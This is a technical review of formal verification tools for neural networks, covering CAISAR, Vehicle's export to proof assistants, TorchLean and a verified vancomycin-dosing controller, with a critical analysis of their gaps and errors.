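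Marabou failed because it doesn't support `Concat`, which CAISAR needs to put the separate numbers back together. Marabou's Python version accepts more operations but reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, all of which nnenum proved in both forms. It also wrongly reported a counterexample to property 10 with the original network, contradicting Marabou's own result.

Alberti and colleagues reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers and suspect that the error on property 10 arises because CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision while the networks use single precision.

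An engineer can detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it. A wrong proof would be far more dangerous, but the comparison revealed none. It also showed that sending one specification to several solvers is useful, because an engineer with only Marabou's Python version might have started retraining a network that was already correct.

### A support vector machine and two pairs of networks

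CAISAR can also turn a support vector machine into a graph that neural network solvers can read. This type of classifier compares its input with selected training examples, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted results. To recognise ten digits, it picks one digit from each of the 45 possible pairs, then chooses the digit that wins most often. In CAISAR's graph, one stage compares the input with the support vectors, the next picks a digit from each pair, and the last counts the wins.

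Alberti and colleagues checked the robustness of one such classifier on ten images of digits, using PyRAT on the converted graph and SAVer on the original. Both tools found the classifier robust for eight images and not for the other two. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per image and SAVer about 0.045 seconds, so the general route was roughly 450 times slower.

SAVer can only verify robustness, though, and no longer seems to be under active development. For other properties of a support vector machine, a slow answer through CAISAR may be the only one available.

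The remaining experiments involve two neural networks at once. One specification, condensed here, states that they give nearly the same result whenever all five inputs lie between 0 and 1:

```
goal nearly_equal:
  forall x. has_length x 5 -> between_0_and_1 x ->
    let gap = (original @@ x)[0] .- (compressed @@ x)[0] in
    (-0.125:t) .<= gap .<= (0.125:t)
```

Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An engineer might then want a proof that the compressed network never differs from the original by more than 0.125. Every solver that Alberti and colleagues tried ran out of time.

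In the other specification, one network's output is a second network's input. If the first network's input changes by at most 0.01, the second network must still choose the right class. nnenum and PyRAT reached no answer within an hour. Marabou's Python version reported that the property was false, which Alberti and colleagues think probably means it found a counterexample. Because that version made errors on ACAS Xu, its answer would need checking.

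These tests show that a user can write such properties in a few lines and that CAISAR can translate them, but not yet that anyone can verify them this way.

### The dispute over edited networks

Vehicle's developers and CAISAR's developers disagree about whether this solves the embedding gap. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey objected in 2024 that CAISAR allows only a restricted class of transformations, and the 2025 survey did not mark it as closing the gap. Later that year, Alberti and colleagues, including survey co-author Girard-Satabin, wrote that CAISAR bridges the gap.

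Part of the disagreement may come from changes in the software. The changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), the tool's entry in the OCaml programming language's package index, dates the first graph editing to version 2.0, released in June 2024, which also added explicit rescaling functions to the ACAS Xu example. Users of earlier versions had to convert 1,500 into 3.9911 themselves, so a criticism of those versions was easy to justify.

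The claim of a restricted class still holds, because graph editing only handles linear arithmetic on vectors of known length. Vehicle's algorithm is also restricted, but in different ways.

Vehicle derives Ξ, a property of the bare network f, and passes it to the solver to prove. CAISAR gives the solver Φ(u∘f∘e) directly, so it needs neither Ξ nor an embedding lemma. The system lemma requires only Φ(u∘f∘e), however it was proved. CAISAR's claim seems right on this point, since the engineer states the property in feet and nnenum answered seven of the ten questions in that form.

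The same experiment favours Vehicle on practicality. Vehicle's compiler would do the conversion itself and give the solver the original network with the rescaled limits. The results in the "rescaled" column are therefore a reasonable estimate of how the solvers would perform on Vehicle's queries. By that estimate, PyRAT would solve six properties instead of two, and Marabou seven instead of none. Daggitt and colleagues' timing of the compiler suggests the conversion would take less than a second.

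Whether a merged network differs from the deployed one, as Roy and colleagues object, depends on the property. For ACAS Xu, the edited file contains the original network plus the rescaling that the aircraft's software has to perform anyway. CAISAR has an option to save this file, so an engineer could in principle install it in the aircraft. The proof and the aircraft would then use the same rescaling operations, whereas Vehicle's users have to assume that the two match.

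However, nobody would deploy a file that subtracts one network's output from another's, so the guarantee depends on CAISAR having copied both networks into it correctly. Vehicle's users similarly have to trust that its compiler did the algebra correctly.

Roy and colleagues also object that solvers can't reuse results about one copy of a network for another copy. The objection applies to nn₃, which contains two copies of nn₁ that aren't marked as identical. The timeouts in the two-network tests are weak evidence for the objection, because each test specifies two separate network files.

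CAISAR's developers also claim that it works with unmodified existing solvers. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software that accompanied an earlier submission of their paper, includes small changes to two of them. Marabou was changed to accept inputs of different shapes, and nnenum to accept a network that uses its input more than once. According to the documentation, this "somewhat contradicts" the claim, but the changes affect only how the solvers read files, not their verification methods.

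That defence is fair for the mathematics, but it matters less to users, because a solver that can't read the edited network doesn't help them, however good its method is. The crashes, the missing `Concat` and probably some of the wrong counterexamples come from how solvers read networks. Developers have mostly tested this step on networks from machine-learning frameworks, which rarely contain the patterns that graph editing produces.

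### Version 5.0 and after

Version 5.0, from December 2025, added global robustness, announced under the heading of confidence-based properties (CAISAR, 2025). Even thousands of local robustness proofs leave most of the input space uncovered. No useful classifier could satisfy a global version that simply required all nearby inputs to get the same class, because inputs on opposite sides of the border between two classes can be arbitrarily close.

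A confidence condition can avoid this problem. The property then requires the class to stay the same only if the network's confidence in its first answer is high enough, which exempts inputs near a border between classes. Because the property compares two runs of the same network over the whole input range, graph editing is useful for expressing it and solvers are slow to check it.

Six months earlier, version 4.0 had added support for quantised networks, which makes it easier to set up comparisons between a network and its compressed copy. OCaml's *package caisar* now lists version 6.0.

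CAISAR's changelog up to version 5.0 contains no entry for training a network from a specification or for exporting a result to a proof assistant. An engineer who found a counterexample to the ACAS Xu property and wanted to retrain the network would have to write the training loss separately and repeat the limits and the rescaling in it.

CAISAR's properties are hard to export to a proof assistant, even though Why3 already sends formulas to interactive provers as well as automatic ones, because CAISAR's operations on networks have no definition in WhyML. `@@` gets its meaning from the interpretation step, which loads the network and calculates with it. Before that step, the formula contains an undefined symbol in place of the network. Afterward, it contains the network's full graph, which is usually far too large for a proof assistant to handle.

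## Exporting a verified property to four proof assistants

Vehicle, like CAISAR, leaves the network undefined in the proof assistant. But it gives the undefined function a type, states the property the solver proved, and, in two of the four assistants it supports, adds a link to the solver's stored result. A proof about the whole car can then use the property without containing the network.

### What the exported file contains

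The user runs two commands, condensed here from Vehicle's tutorial:

```
vehicle verify --specification car.vcl --verifier Marabou \
               --network controller:controller.onnx --cache result
vehicle export --target Agda --cache result --output CarSpec.agda
```

The first command runs the solver and saves the outcome in a cache, here named `result`. The second writes a file for Agda, a programming language in which proofs are programs. For the car, the main part of that file looks like this, with the names from the earlier specification:

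```
postulate controller : Input → Output

normalise : Input → Input
normalise x = foreach (λ i → ((x ! i) ⊕ 4) ÷ 8)

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → ReadingsInRange x → CancelsForecast x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "result" }
```

The keyword `postulate` introduces a function with a type but no definition. An Agda user can apply `controller` to two sensor readings inside a larger definition, such as the rule that updates the car's velocity, but can't run it, so Agda can't simulate the car. The Vehicle manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* (interactive theorem prover, another name for a proof assistant) explains that an Agda extension could in principle send inputs to the real network and return the results. Nobody has built one, and the manual describes doing so as a significant undertaking.

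The induction in the car's safety proof uses the theorem `safe`, which states a fact about the controller. The theorem is in metres because Vehicle exports `normalise` along with the property. Agda users therefore work with Φ, the property in meaningful quantities, although Marabou worked on queries with limits such as 0.09375 and 5.25. They don't have to prove the embedding lemma in Agda, because the compiler's algebra replaces it.

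Parameters such as a robustness radius arrive in the file as ordinary numbers. Datasets, like networks, arrive as names without definitions.

### Checking a hash instead of rerunning the solver

The proof of `safe` is a call to `checkSpecification`, a macro (a small program that Agda runs while checking the file). The macro calls Vehicle to check the cache, which holds the solver's result, the location of the ONNX file and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing one weight in the network changes the hash.

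If the ONNX file still has the recorded hash, Vehicle confirms the result and Agda accepts `safe`. If someone has retrained the network, the hashes differ, and Agda rejects `safe` along with every theorem that depends on it. The engineer then has to run the solver on the new network.

Daggitt and colleagues decided in 2022 not to have the macro call Marabou directly, because Marabou took about 20 seconds to prove the car's two queries on a mid-range laptop and the user couldn't have worked on the file in the meantime. Even for the car, fifty checks in an afternoon would mean about 17 minutes of waiting.

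The hash check has gaps. Agda saves its results and runs the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes, so the check can miss a network retrained during the same session. Daggitt and colleagues also reported that, in the 2022 version, the macro would still succeed if a user edited the generated file to change the limit from 1.25 to 0.25. Vehicle had stored a hash of the Agda file too, but couldn't check the file against it because an Agda macro can't identify the file it is running in.

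The user can also export a specification without naming a cache. Vehicle then turns every property into a postulate, and Agda accepts the postulate whether or not a solver has checked the property.

### Two meanings of `Bool`

Translating the formulas themselves is harder than it looks, because Agda and Rocq distinguish between two things that Vehicle's users write as `Bool`. One is a test that a program can run to get `true` or `false`, such as whether a given fraction is at most 0. An `if` can use the result to choose a branch. The other is a proposition, which a person has to prove. "For every x, the network's output is at least 0" is a proposition, because no program can try every x and Agda can't run the network at all.

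In the 2022 version of the language, `safe` had type `Prop`, for proposition, rather than `Bool`. Daggitt and colleagues have since dropped the distinction because people who work in machine learning may not know it. The compiler now has to work out whether each expression should be a Boolean or a proposition.

Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2026 paper with a function that appears in both roles:

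```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

calc : Real -> Real
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

The function `calc` returns 0 for positive numbers and 1 for all others. It has to run a test to do this, so its `neg` must swap `true` and `false`. In `safe`, `neg` applies to a statement about all real numbers and an undefined network, so it must turn a proposition into its logical negation. No single Agda function does both, so the compiler has to produce two.

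It does so with the type-checker that also prepares specifications for training and explains rejected queries:

1. The compiler replaces `Bool`, `not`, `<=` and the other logical operations with versions that could mean either a test or a proposition. It leaves a blank for the choice.
2. It looks at `neg`. Nothing in the definition settles the choice, so the type-checker makes the blank an extra, hidden argument of the function. Each use of `neg` can now fill it in differently.
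3. It looks at `calc`. The condition of an `if` must be a test, so the blank in this call becomes "test".
4. It looks at `safe`. A `forall` over real numbers always gives a proposition, so the blank in this call becomes "proposition".
5. It makes a separate copy of `neg` for each meaning that the specification uses.

In the resulting Agda code, `calc` calls `negBool` and `safe` calls `negProp`:

```
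negBool : Bool → Bool
negBool b = not b

negProp : Set → Set
negProp b = ¬ b
```

`Set` is Agda's name for the type of types, and it appears here because an Agda proposition is a type whose members are its proofs. If a user puts a `forall` over real numbers in an `if` condition, the two rules conflict, and Vehicle can report an error instead of writing a file that Agda would reject.

Daggitt and colleagues give a short pen-and-paper proof that this translation preserves the meaning of a specification. The proof assumes that the type-checker and the step that makes the copies are correct, and it covers the translation only as far as an intermediate language that all the exporters share. A separate piece of code then prints the result in the notation of each proof assistant.

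### Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra

Vehicle's developers started with Agda because they knew it well. To add another proof assistant, they write a compiler function that prints the intermediate language in that assistant's notation, and a companion library that supplies whatever the assistant lacks. They have done this for Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car theorem in all four systems. The table combines their published comparison with details from the generated files.

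| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | postulate | parameter | fixed but arbitrary function | opaque function |
| Property | theorem proved by a macro | axiom, or lemma checked against the cache | assumption of a locale | axiom |
| Numbers | fractions | reals | reals | reals |
| Tensor sizes in types | yes | yes | through special subtypes | no |
| Cache support | yes | yes | no | no |
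| Tensor library, lines | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Rest of companion library, lines | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Exporter in the compiler, lines | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |

The cache row matters most to someone who expects to retrain the network. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the car theorem would still pass after retraining, even if the new controller steered off the road. According to Vehicle's manual, Isabelle users are responsible for making sure the exported file is up to date. In the manual's default mode for Rocq, the property is an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. If the user supplies a cache, the property becomes a lemma, and Rocq has Vehicle compare the file hashes before accepting it.

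In Isabelle/HOL, Vehicle instead puts the network and its property in a locale, a named set of assumptions that later theorems can build on. The system lemma proved there has the form "for any controller with this property, the car stays on the road". The assumption therefore remains part of the theorem, whereas an axiom in Rocq or Imandra holds everywhere. If a faulty solver "proved" a property that no function could have, a user could derive any statement from the resulting axiom, including false ones unrelated to cars. In a locale, the error would affect only the theorems that rely on that locale.

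A locale is also slightly inconvenient because Vehicle defines functions such as `normalise` outside it, where `controller` doesn't exist. Each of these functions therefore takes the controller as an extra argument, even if it never uses it.

The proof assistants represent numbers differently because their libraries differ. Agda's standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so Vehicle translates `Real` into fractions. This is safe for a ReLU network with fractional weights, because adding, multiplying and replacing negative numbers with zero always turn fractions into fractions, but it is unsafe for a network that uses tanh, a smooth activation function whose values are usually irrational.

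Rocq's MathComp Analysis is an extensive library of real analysis, and Isabelle/HOL has much of the same mathematics. Imandra has exact real numbers but lacks exponentials, logarithms, limits and derivatives. The car's model needs none of these because it uses only addition and multiplication by constants.

Tensors took more work. The Rocq version stores a tensor as a matrix, so a 2 × 3 × 4 tensor becomes a single row of 24 numbers and a record of its shape. Rocq's mathematical library already had many theorems about matrices, and most of the algebraic laws for tensors can be proved from them in one line each. The library's maintainers have since adopted the new code.

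Isabelle/HOL already had a tensor library, but its types don't record sizes. Adding tensors of different shapes gives a special value named `undefined`. Vehicle's type-checker has already ruled out such additions in the specification, but proofs in Isabelle also need the fact that the controller returns exactly one number. Without it, looking up that number might give `undefined`. The exporter therefore defines a new type for each shape, such as "tensors of shape [2]", and proves that the type isn't empty, as Isabelle requires.

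Formulas have to mix values of these new types with ordinary tensors. Isabelle can convert between types automatically, but it doesn't allow circular conversions. Daggitt and colleagues added a third tensor type to avoid them. Functions accept ordinary tensors and return the third type, which Isabelle can convert into either of the others. This workaround may explain why the Isabelle exporter is the longest of the four.

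### Why Vehicle is not part of a proof assistant

In most projects that connect automatic solvers to proof assistants or verification languages, the user writes the property in the assistant's own language, and a command there translates it for the solver. Daggitt and colleagues considered this approach for Vehicle but decided against it, mainly because a neural network needs so much software outside the assistant.

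Their first reason is size. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has about 3,500 operators, and a trained network may have millions of weights. Earlier attempts to put trained networks into Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three operators and had trouble with larger networks. Daggitt and Komendantskaya both worked on the Imandra attempt, *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022), so they were partly judging their own earlier work.

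Training was another obstacle, because they knew of no proof assistant that could work with the usual machine-learning libraries. Even compiling a property into queries might be too slow inside a proof assistant if the input tensors are large. Physical systems often run their networks on custom chips, which no proof assistant they knew of supported.

An implementation inside Rocq would also limit who could use the result. It would be useless to someone working in Isabelle. Machine-learning engineers who only want to train and verify a network are unlikely to learn a proof assistant to do it, but they may try a Python package.

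The amount of code supports the argument about reuse. Vehicle's training and verification parts take about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, while the four exporters total 3,335 lines. A team that built everything inside one proof assistant would have to write something like the training and verification code again to support another.

One drawback that Daggitt and colleagues accept is that proofs in the proof assistant depend on Vehicle's compiler, which might translate a formula in the specification into one with a different meaning. They consider this risk low because the language is small and the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it.

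The Rocq file printed in their own paper seems to contain an error of this kind. Its version of `normalise` computes

```
x^^i + const_t (4 : R) / const_t (8 : R)
```

where `x^^i` is one sensor reading. Rocq, like ordinary arithmetic, divides before it adds, so this means s + 4/8, or s + 0.5. The specification has (s + 4)/8, and the Agda and Imandra files group the terms correctly. For a reading of 2 metres, the network should receive 0.75, but in Rocq it receives 2.5.

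Rocq can't detect this error. The expression has the right type, and the network is undefined, so no calculation can reveal the mistake. `safe` then becomes an axiom that the controller cancels the forecast when it receives s + 0.5, which Marabou never checked. If the model of the car uses the same `normalise`, the induction still works, but the theorem is about a car with different software. The proof on paper doesn't exclude this error, because it arises when the exporter prints the file. The error reopens the embedding gap where the user has little reason to look, though adding one pair of brackets would correct it.

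The other drawback is that users cannot reason about the network's internals in the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical system of this kind that needs such reasoning. They suggest that if a network did have meaningful parts, an engineer could probably split it into several networks and specify each one.

### Networks inside Lean and Imandra

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and represents networks inside Lean, a proof assistant that Vehicle doesn't yet support. An engineer defines and trains a network with commands modelled on PyTorch's, and Lean stores it as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning. Lean can evaluate the same graph with real numbers for a proof, with 32-bit floating-point numbers to run the network, or with intervals to bound its possible outputs.

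Their reason is that a solver usually analyses an exported copy of a network, and the export may change what the network computes, so a proof can be about a different function from the original network's. In one of their examples, a program adds a list of biases along the wrong axis of a tensor. The result has a plausible shape and the program keeps running, but it computes a different function. Vehicle's hash wouldn't detect this, because it only shows that the ONNX file hasn't changed since verification. Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2025) had the same worry about Rocq and wrote the first formally verified converter for bringing trained networks into it.

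TorchLean weakens part of the case for a separate language. It supports training inside a proof assistant, including on GPUs, and covers far more than three operators, including convolution and attention. George and colleagues also proved that TorchLean computes gradients correctly, under stated conditions on each operation. Vehicle has no comparable proof because it leaves gradient computation to the machine-learning framework.

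The networks that George and colleagues verified are still small, and some of the work is very slow:

- For a classifier of 8 × 8 pictures of digits, Lean certified 318 of 360 test pictures as robust to changes of 0.02 per input. The network classified 349 of them correctly. It has 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer, so it has only 650 weights and biases.
- On 30 robustness queries about MNIST networks, Lean's best methods proved 6. A stronger method running outside Lean found bounds good enough for 13, but these count as Lean results only after Lean has checked them.
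- For a controller with layers of 100 neurons, one round of searching for violations took about 1,212 seconds in Lean and 0.015 seconds in Python, a factor of roughly 80,000. Lean was simulating floating-point arithmetic bit by bit.

Even the six MNIST results depend on more than Lean's logic. A Python program converts the ONNX files before Lean reads them, so an imported network can still differ from the original. To save time, Lean also checked the bounds with the computer's floating-point arithmetic, which its logical core can't reason about. The proofs also don't cover the fast code for graphics processors. George and colleagues list these limits and say that they aren't trying to beat specialised solvers.

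By comparison, the car's controller has over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou needed 20 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors Vehicle, since the car property involves two inputs and an MNIST picture has 784. But it shows that leaving the network out of the proof assistant helps, because the difficulty of the car proof in Agda then doesn't depend on the network's size.

Work in Imandra lies between these two approaches. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues leave the search for a proof to Marabou and use Imandra to check the certificate that Marabou produces. Imandra represents the network as a table of linear equations and a list of ReLU neurons, and calculates with exact numbers. On two benchmarks, this took between four and five times as long as Marabou's own verification and checking. That is far below TorchLean's factor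 of 80,000, although the tasks differ.

Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect such checkers to Vehicle. In Isabelle/HOL, the locale can already accept the result. A user could supply a concrete network and a checked proof that it has the assumed property, and Isabelle would then turn every theorem in the locale into a theorem about that network. The proof assistant would need the network only for this final step, so the person proving that the car stays on the road would still work with an undefined function and a property in metres.

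## A drug-dosing controller taken through every step

The car's safety proof needed only addition and multiplication by constants, and nobody used Vehicle's training backend for its controller. A second case is a device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. It uses all three backends on one specification, and its proof also needs exponentials and calculus. It is the final case study in Daggitt and colleagues' 2026 paper, and *Vancomycert* describes it in more detail.

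Vancomycin has a narrow range of suitable concentrations. Too low a concentration may fail to cure the infection, and too high a one can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* cites a hospital study in which the drug harmed the kidneys of 31.7% of patients.

### The device and the model of the body

At regular intervals the network receives five numbers and returns the size of the next dose. The specification covers these ranges:

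- drug concentration in the blood, from 0 to a limit called C_safe
- temperature, from 36.5 to 40 °C
- white blood cell count, from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre
- age, from 18 to 89
- weight, from 50 to 100 kg

The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V_d. A swallowed dose enters the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant k_a and leaves at a rate set by an elimination constant k_e. At time t after a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

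C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V_d · (k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

The concentration rises from zero, peaks and then decays. Setting the slope to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e).

The peak time doesn't depend on the dose, and the height of the peak is proportional to it. The Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print sets k_a to 4.5, k_e to 3.5, V_d to 10 and C_safe to 30, with an interval of 2 between doses. With these values, the peak comes after about 0.25 time units, and its height is 0.0415 times the dose.

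For a series of doses, the model adds up one such curve per dose, each starting when the patient takes that dose. Elimination in this model is proportional to concentration, so the sum is exact and includes no safety margin. Both papers call it an overestimate, on the grounds that the body eliminates the drug faster when more of it is present, but the model already accounts for that.

### From the theorem to one dose

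The theorem is that the total concentration never exceeds C_safe, no matter how many doses are given. Marabou can't check this, because it involves the whole history of doses. So the proof needs a property that covers only a single decision but is strong enough to imply the theorem.

Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose. If the drug already in the blood can only decline from then on, the total can never exceed c plus the peak of the new dose. So it is enough that, for every input x in the permitted ranges,

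c + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe,

where N is the network and c is the first of its five inputs. With the exported values, a patient at 20 may receive a dose of up to about 240, and a patient with no drug in the blood up to about 720.

The concentration from an earlier dose declines only after it has peaked, so the theorem assumes that doses are at least t* apart. Without this assumption, the property would not guarantee that the total concentration stays within the limit. Suppose a patient with no drug in the blood takes a dose of 700, and the device measures again after only 0.05 time units. The concentration has reached 12.9, so the property would permit another 400. The patient would still be absorbing most of both doses, and the concentration would climb to about 45, which is 50% above the limit.

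### The induction

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. With one dose, the result follows directly from the property. Suppose the total stays within the limit for the first n doses, and the patient takes another dose at time T. There are two cases.

**Up to time T.** The new dose has had no effect, so the total is the same as for the first n doses.

After time T, every earlier dose is past its peak, so the earlier doses together contribute no more than the amount c they contributed at T. By the induction hypothesis, c is between 0 and C_safe, so the network's property applies to it. The new dose adds at most its peak, and the property ensures that c plus that peak is at most C_safe.

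The second case also requires doses to be non-negative. A negative dose makes no physical sense, but a network could return one, and the resulting curve would rise after T instead of falling. The specification therefore excludes negative doses with a separate property, `nonNeg`.

The definitions leave a small gap at the start of treatment. If the patient already has some drug in the blood, the network uses that concentration to choose the first dose, but the formula for the total counts only doses the device gave. For a patient who starts at 25, the theorem therefore bounds only the part of the drug that came from the device. This looks easy to fix, since the earlier drug would only decay and could be added to the total as one more term.

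### What Marabou proves and what Rocq proves

Marabou needs linear inequalities with known coefficients, but the height of the peak depends on a logarithm and two exponentials. Vehicle can't express these functions, and their values may be irrational. The user therefore calculates bounds on the exponentials outside Vehicle and passes them in as parameters. For the exported values, e^(−k_e·t*) lies between 0.4149 and 0.4150, and e^(−k_a·t*) lies between 0.3227 and 0.3228.

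The specification combines these bounds so that they overestimate the peak. If k_a is greater than k_e, it takes the upper bound for the first exponential and the lower bound for the second. If k_e is greater, both choices are reversed. (The explanation in *Vancomycert* has the signs for the two cases the wrong way round, but the specification is right.) The compiler then multiplies out the constants, which reduces the model of the body to one coefficient:

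concentration + 0.041535 × dose ≤ 30.

The exact coefficient is about 0.041495, so the approximation lowers the largest permitted dose by only about 0.1%.

Vehicle assumes the bounds without checking them, but Rocq proves them with CoqInterval, a library for such inequalities. If someone entered 0.41 instead of 0.415 as the upper bound for the first exponential, Marabou could accept a dose of 760 for a patient with no drug in the blood, and the concentration would peak at about 31.5. However, the Rocq proof would fail because the exponential is greater than 0.41.

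Rocq also handles the calculus, the condition on the interval and the induction. The proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses roughly 200 definitions and theorems from existing libraries. Daggitt and colleagues also proved a theorem missing from those libraries, about the derivative of the larger of two functions, and contributed it to MathComp Analysis.

The Rocq argument works for any distinct positive k_a and k_e, while Marabou's result holds only for the numbers in its query. Using a different patient's constants therefore requires a new solver run and new numerical bounds, but the same induction still applies.

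The command that Daggitt and colleagues print sets k_a to 3.5 and k_e to 4.5, but their exported file has the two values swapped. The predicted peak is 22% lower with the command's values, so a network verified with them could overdose a patient whose constants match the exported file. The error seems most likely to be in the printed command, because Vehicle stores the parameter values with the solver's result and uses that record for the export.

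### A limit that the network can't reach exactly

The property allows the total to equal C_safe, so the negation sent to the solver requires a total strictly greater than C_safe. Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities, and Vehicle replaces "greater than" with "at least". *Vancomycert* calls this replacement unsound, but for a "for every" property it can only cause false alarms, because a search that finds no total of at least C_safe also rules out every greater total.

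Here a false alarm is certain. At a concentration of exactly C_safe, the only safe dose is zero, and the total then equals C_safe, which the relaxed query counts as a violation. Requiring the total to be strictly less than C_safe would give Marabou a query it can handle, but no network could meet that requirement at C_safe without a negative dose. The specification therefore splits the property in two:

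- `safeFar`: if the concentration is at most 99% of C_safe, the concentration plus the new peak must be less than C_safe.
- `safeNear`: if it is between 99% and 100% of C_safe, the dose must be less than 0.001, which counts as zero.

Similarly, `nonNeg` now requires a dose greater than zero, so the developers add a small constant to the network's output when they export it.

The theorem holds only if the device's software rounds tiny doses down to zero. At exactly C_safe, the network must return a positive dose, and any positive dose would take the total over the limit. The excess would be at most about 0.00004, which is medically unimportant but would still make the theorem false.

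### The network and its training

The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons and is about a hundredth of the size of the car's controller. Its training data are about 2,400 decisions from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a hand-written rule chooses a dose every 12 hours. Daggitt and colleagues also trained it with the loss that Vehicle compiled from the specification, and Marabou then proved that the trained network satisfies its safety properties.

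*Vancomycert* states that nobody evaluated how well the network doses, because the aim was only to show that training could produce a network with the property. Neither paper compares the network with one trained on the simulated data alone, so it is unclear whether the compiled loss was necessary.

The two papers also differ on the embedding function. The specification in *Vancomycert* subtracts the mean of the training data from each input and divides by the standard deviation. The Rocq file printed by Daggitt and colleagues passes the measurements straight to the network. This would be correct if the ONNX file for that version did the rescaling itself. If it didn't, and the network had been trained on rescaled data, Rocq would still accept the proof, but an age of 60 would be far outside the training range and the proof would describe a different controller from the one intended for use.

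### How well the model fits a patient

The simulation adjusts V_d to each patient's age and weight, but the specification has to keep it fixed, because dividing the dose by a quantity that depends on weight would make the property non-linear. One solver run therefore treats patients of 50 kg and 100 kg as having the same volume. If the true volume were 8 instead of 10, every peak would be a quarter higher. A cautious user could run the solver with the smallest plausible volume, since a larger one only lowers the peaks.

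Unlike the car theorem, the dosing theorem assumes perfect measurements. If the true concentration were 20 but the device measured 18, the property would permit a dose that took the total to about 32. As with the car, the remedy would be to subtract the largest possible error from the margin.

Temperature and white cell count change during treatment, but the Rocq proof fixes both at their starting values. *Vancomycert* argues that this is harmless because the property concerns only the drug concentration, to which the other two are irrelevant. However, the network uses both to choose the dose, so the changes are harmless only because Marabou checked every combination in the permitted ranges, and only while the patient stays inside those ranges. The simulation keeps its patients within set limits, but a real patient's white cell count could easily drop below 7,500 during recovery, since healthy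 counts are often lower, and the proof would then no longer apply.

The exported constants look like placeholders. With an elimination constant of 3.5 and an interval of 2, less than 1% of a dose's peak concentration remains when the patient takes the next one, so the drug hardly builds up across doses, although the main purpose of the induction is to control that build-up. The units are also doubtful, because *Vancomycert* gives concentrations in millimoles per litre, and 30 millimoles of vancomycin weigh more than 40 grams. The usual clinical unit is milligrams per litre, and the tools would not detect the difference.

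Vancomycin is also an odd choice for a model of swallowed doses. According to the European Medicines Agency, the oral form is for infection with *Clostridium difficile*, which affects the gut. Doctors give the drug intravenously for severe infections elsewhere in the body. The developers suggest their method works for any oral drug, and another drug might have been a better example.

### Safe but useless

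A network that never gives a dose satisfies the original property. The stricter version excludes a dose of exactly zero, but a network that always returns 0.0005 satisfies all three parts of it. The theorem would then hold even though the device would round every dose down to zero and leave the infection untreated.

Requiring a minimum concentration would exclude such a network, but it would take another property and another induction. No controller could meet that minimum with the exported constants either. If the peak can't exceed 30 and less than 1% of it remains at the next dose, the concentration can't stay above even 1.

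Clinical trials are needed to show whether a dosing method helps patients. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports on a randomised trial at Ghent University Hospital of doses chosen with a model of the individual patient. The network has not been tested in such a trial.

### Reachability tools and fixed periods

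A reachability tool would start with a set of possible patients, compute a set that contains every state they could be in one step later, and repeat. Each set is usually somewhat too large, and the excess tends to grow from step to step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett compared six tools in *Closing the Loop* (2026), using 12 standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The requirements hold in eight of the problems. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of these, and no tool proved the other two, which involved a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

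Covering only a limited period is less of a drawback for a course of antibiotics than for a car. Two doses a day for 24 days makes 48 steps, if one step can cover the time between doses. These tools also work without human guidance, whereas someone had to find the dosing property and write 1,200 lines of proof. They can check both that a system avoids danger and that it reaches a goal. For instance, requiring the patient's temperature to return to normal within 24 days would rule out the device that never gives a dose.

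The Rocq proof doesn't become harder or less precise as the number of doses grows, and the same induction works for patients with different constants.

### The same split with KeYmaera X

The closest earlier work is the split proof by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. For adaptive cruise control, they proved in KeYmaera X that a car never hits the one ahead if it only takes actions from a permitted set. The proof relies on the condition

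2Bp ≥ v²,

where p is the distance to the car ahead, v is the relative speed and B is the strongest braking. It means that the car still has room to avoid a crash by braking hard. A program then derived a formula for the permitted actions, and their solver, NCubeV, checked whether the network always chose one of them.

NCubeV found that one network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of inputs, some of which led to crashes. After two more rounds of training focused on those regions, NCubeV verified the network in 124 seconds. The guarantee has no time limit, but it excludes very small distances, where the car would need a backup braking system.

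Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of this problem's states. Only one, NNV, proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to establish safety for a tenth of a second of driving. CLIPPER has since verified 50 steps of a cruise-control benchmark in half a second, but with a different controller. Teuber and colleagues then tried to show with NNV that the car never leaves the region where 2Bp ≥ v². Because NNV couldn't represent the curved boundary exactly, they had to leave out states close to it. With some settings, even the original network, which was known to cause crashes, then passed NNV's check.

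A pen-and-paper theorem joins their two proofs. It covers a wide class of networks and systems, so they didn't need a new argument for each network, but they had no program to check the whole chain for a particular case. In the dosing case, both halves come from one specification, and Rocq checks that the exported properties imply the theorem about the patient.

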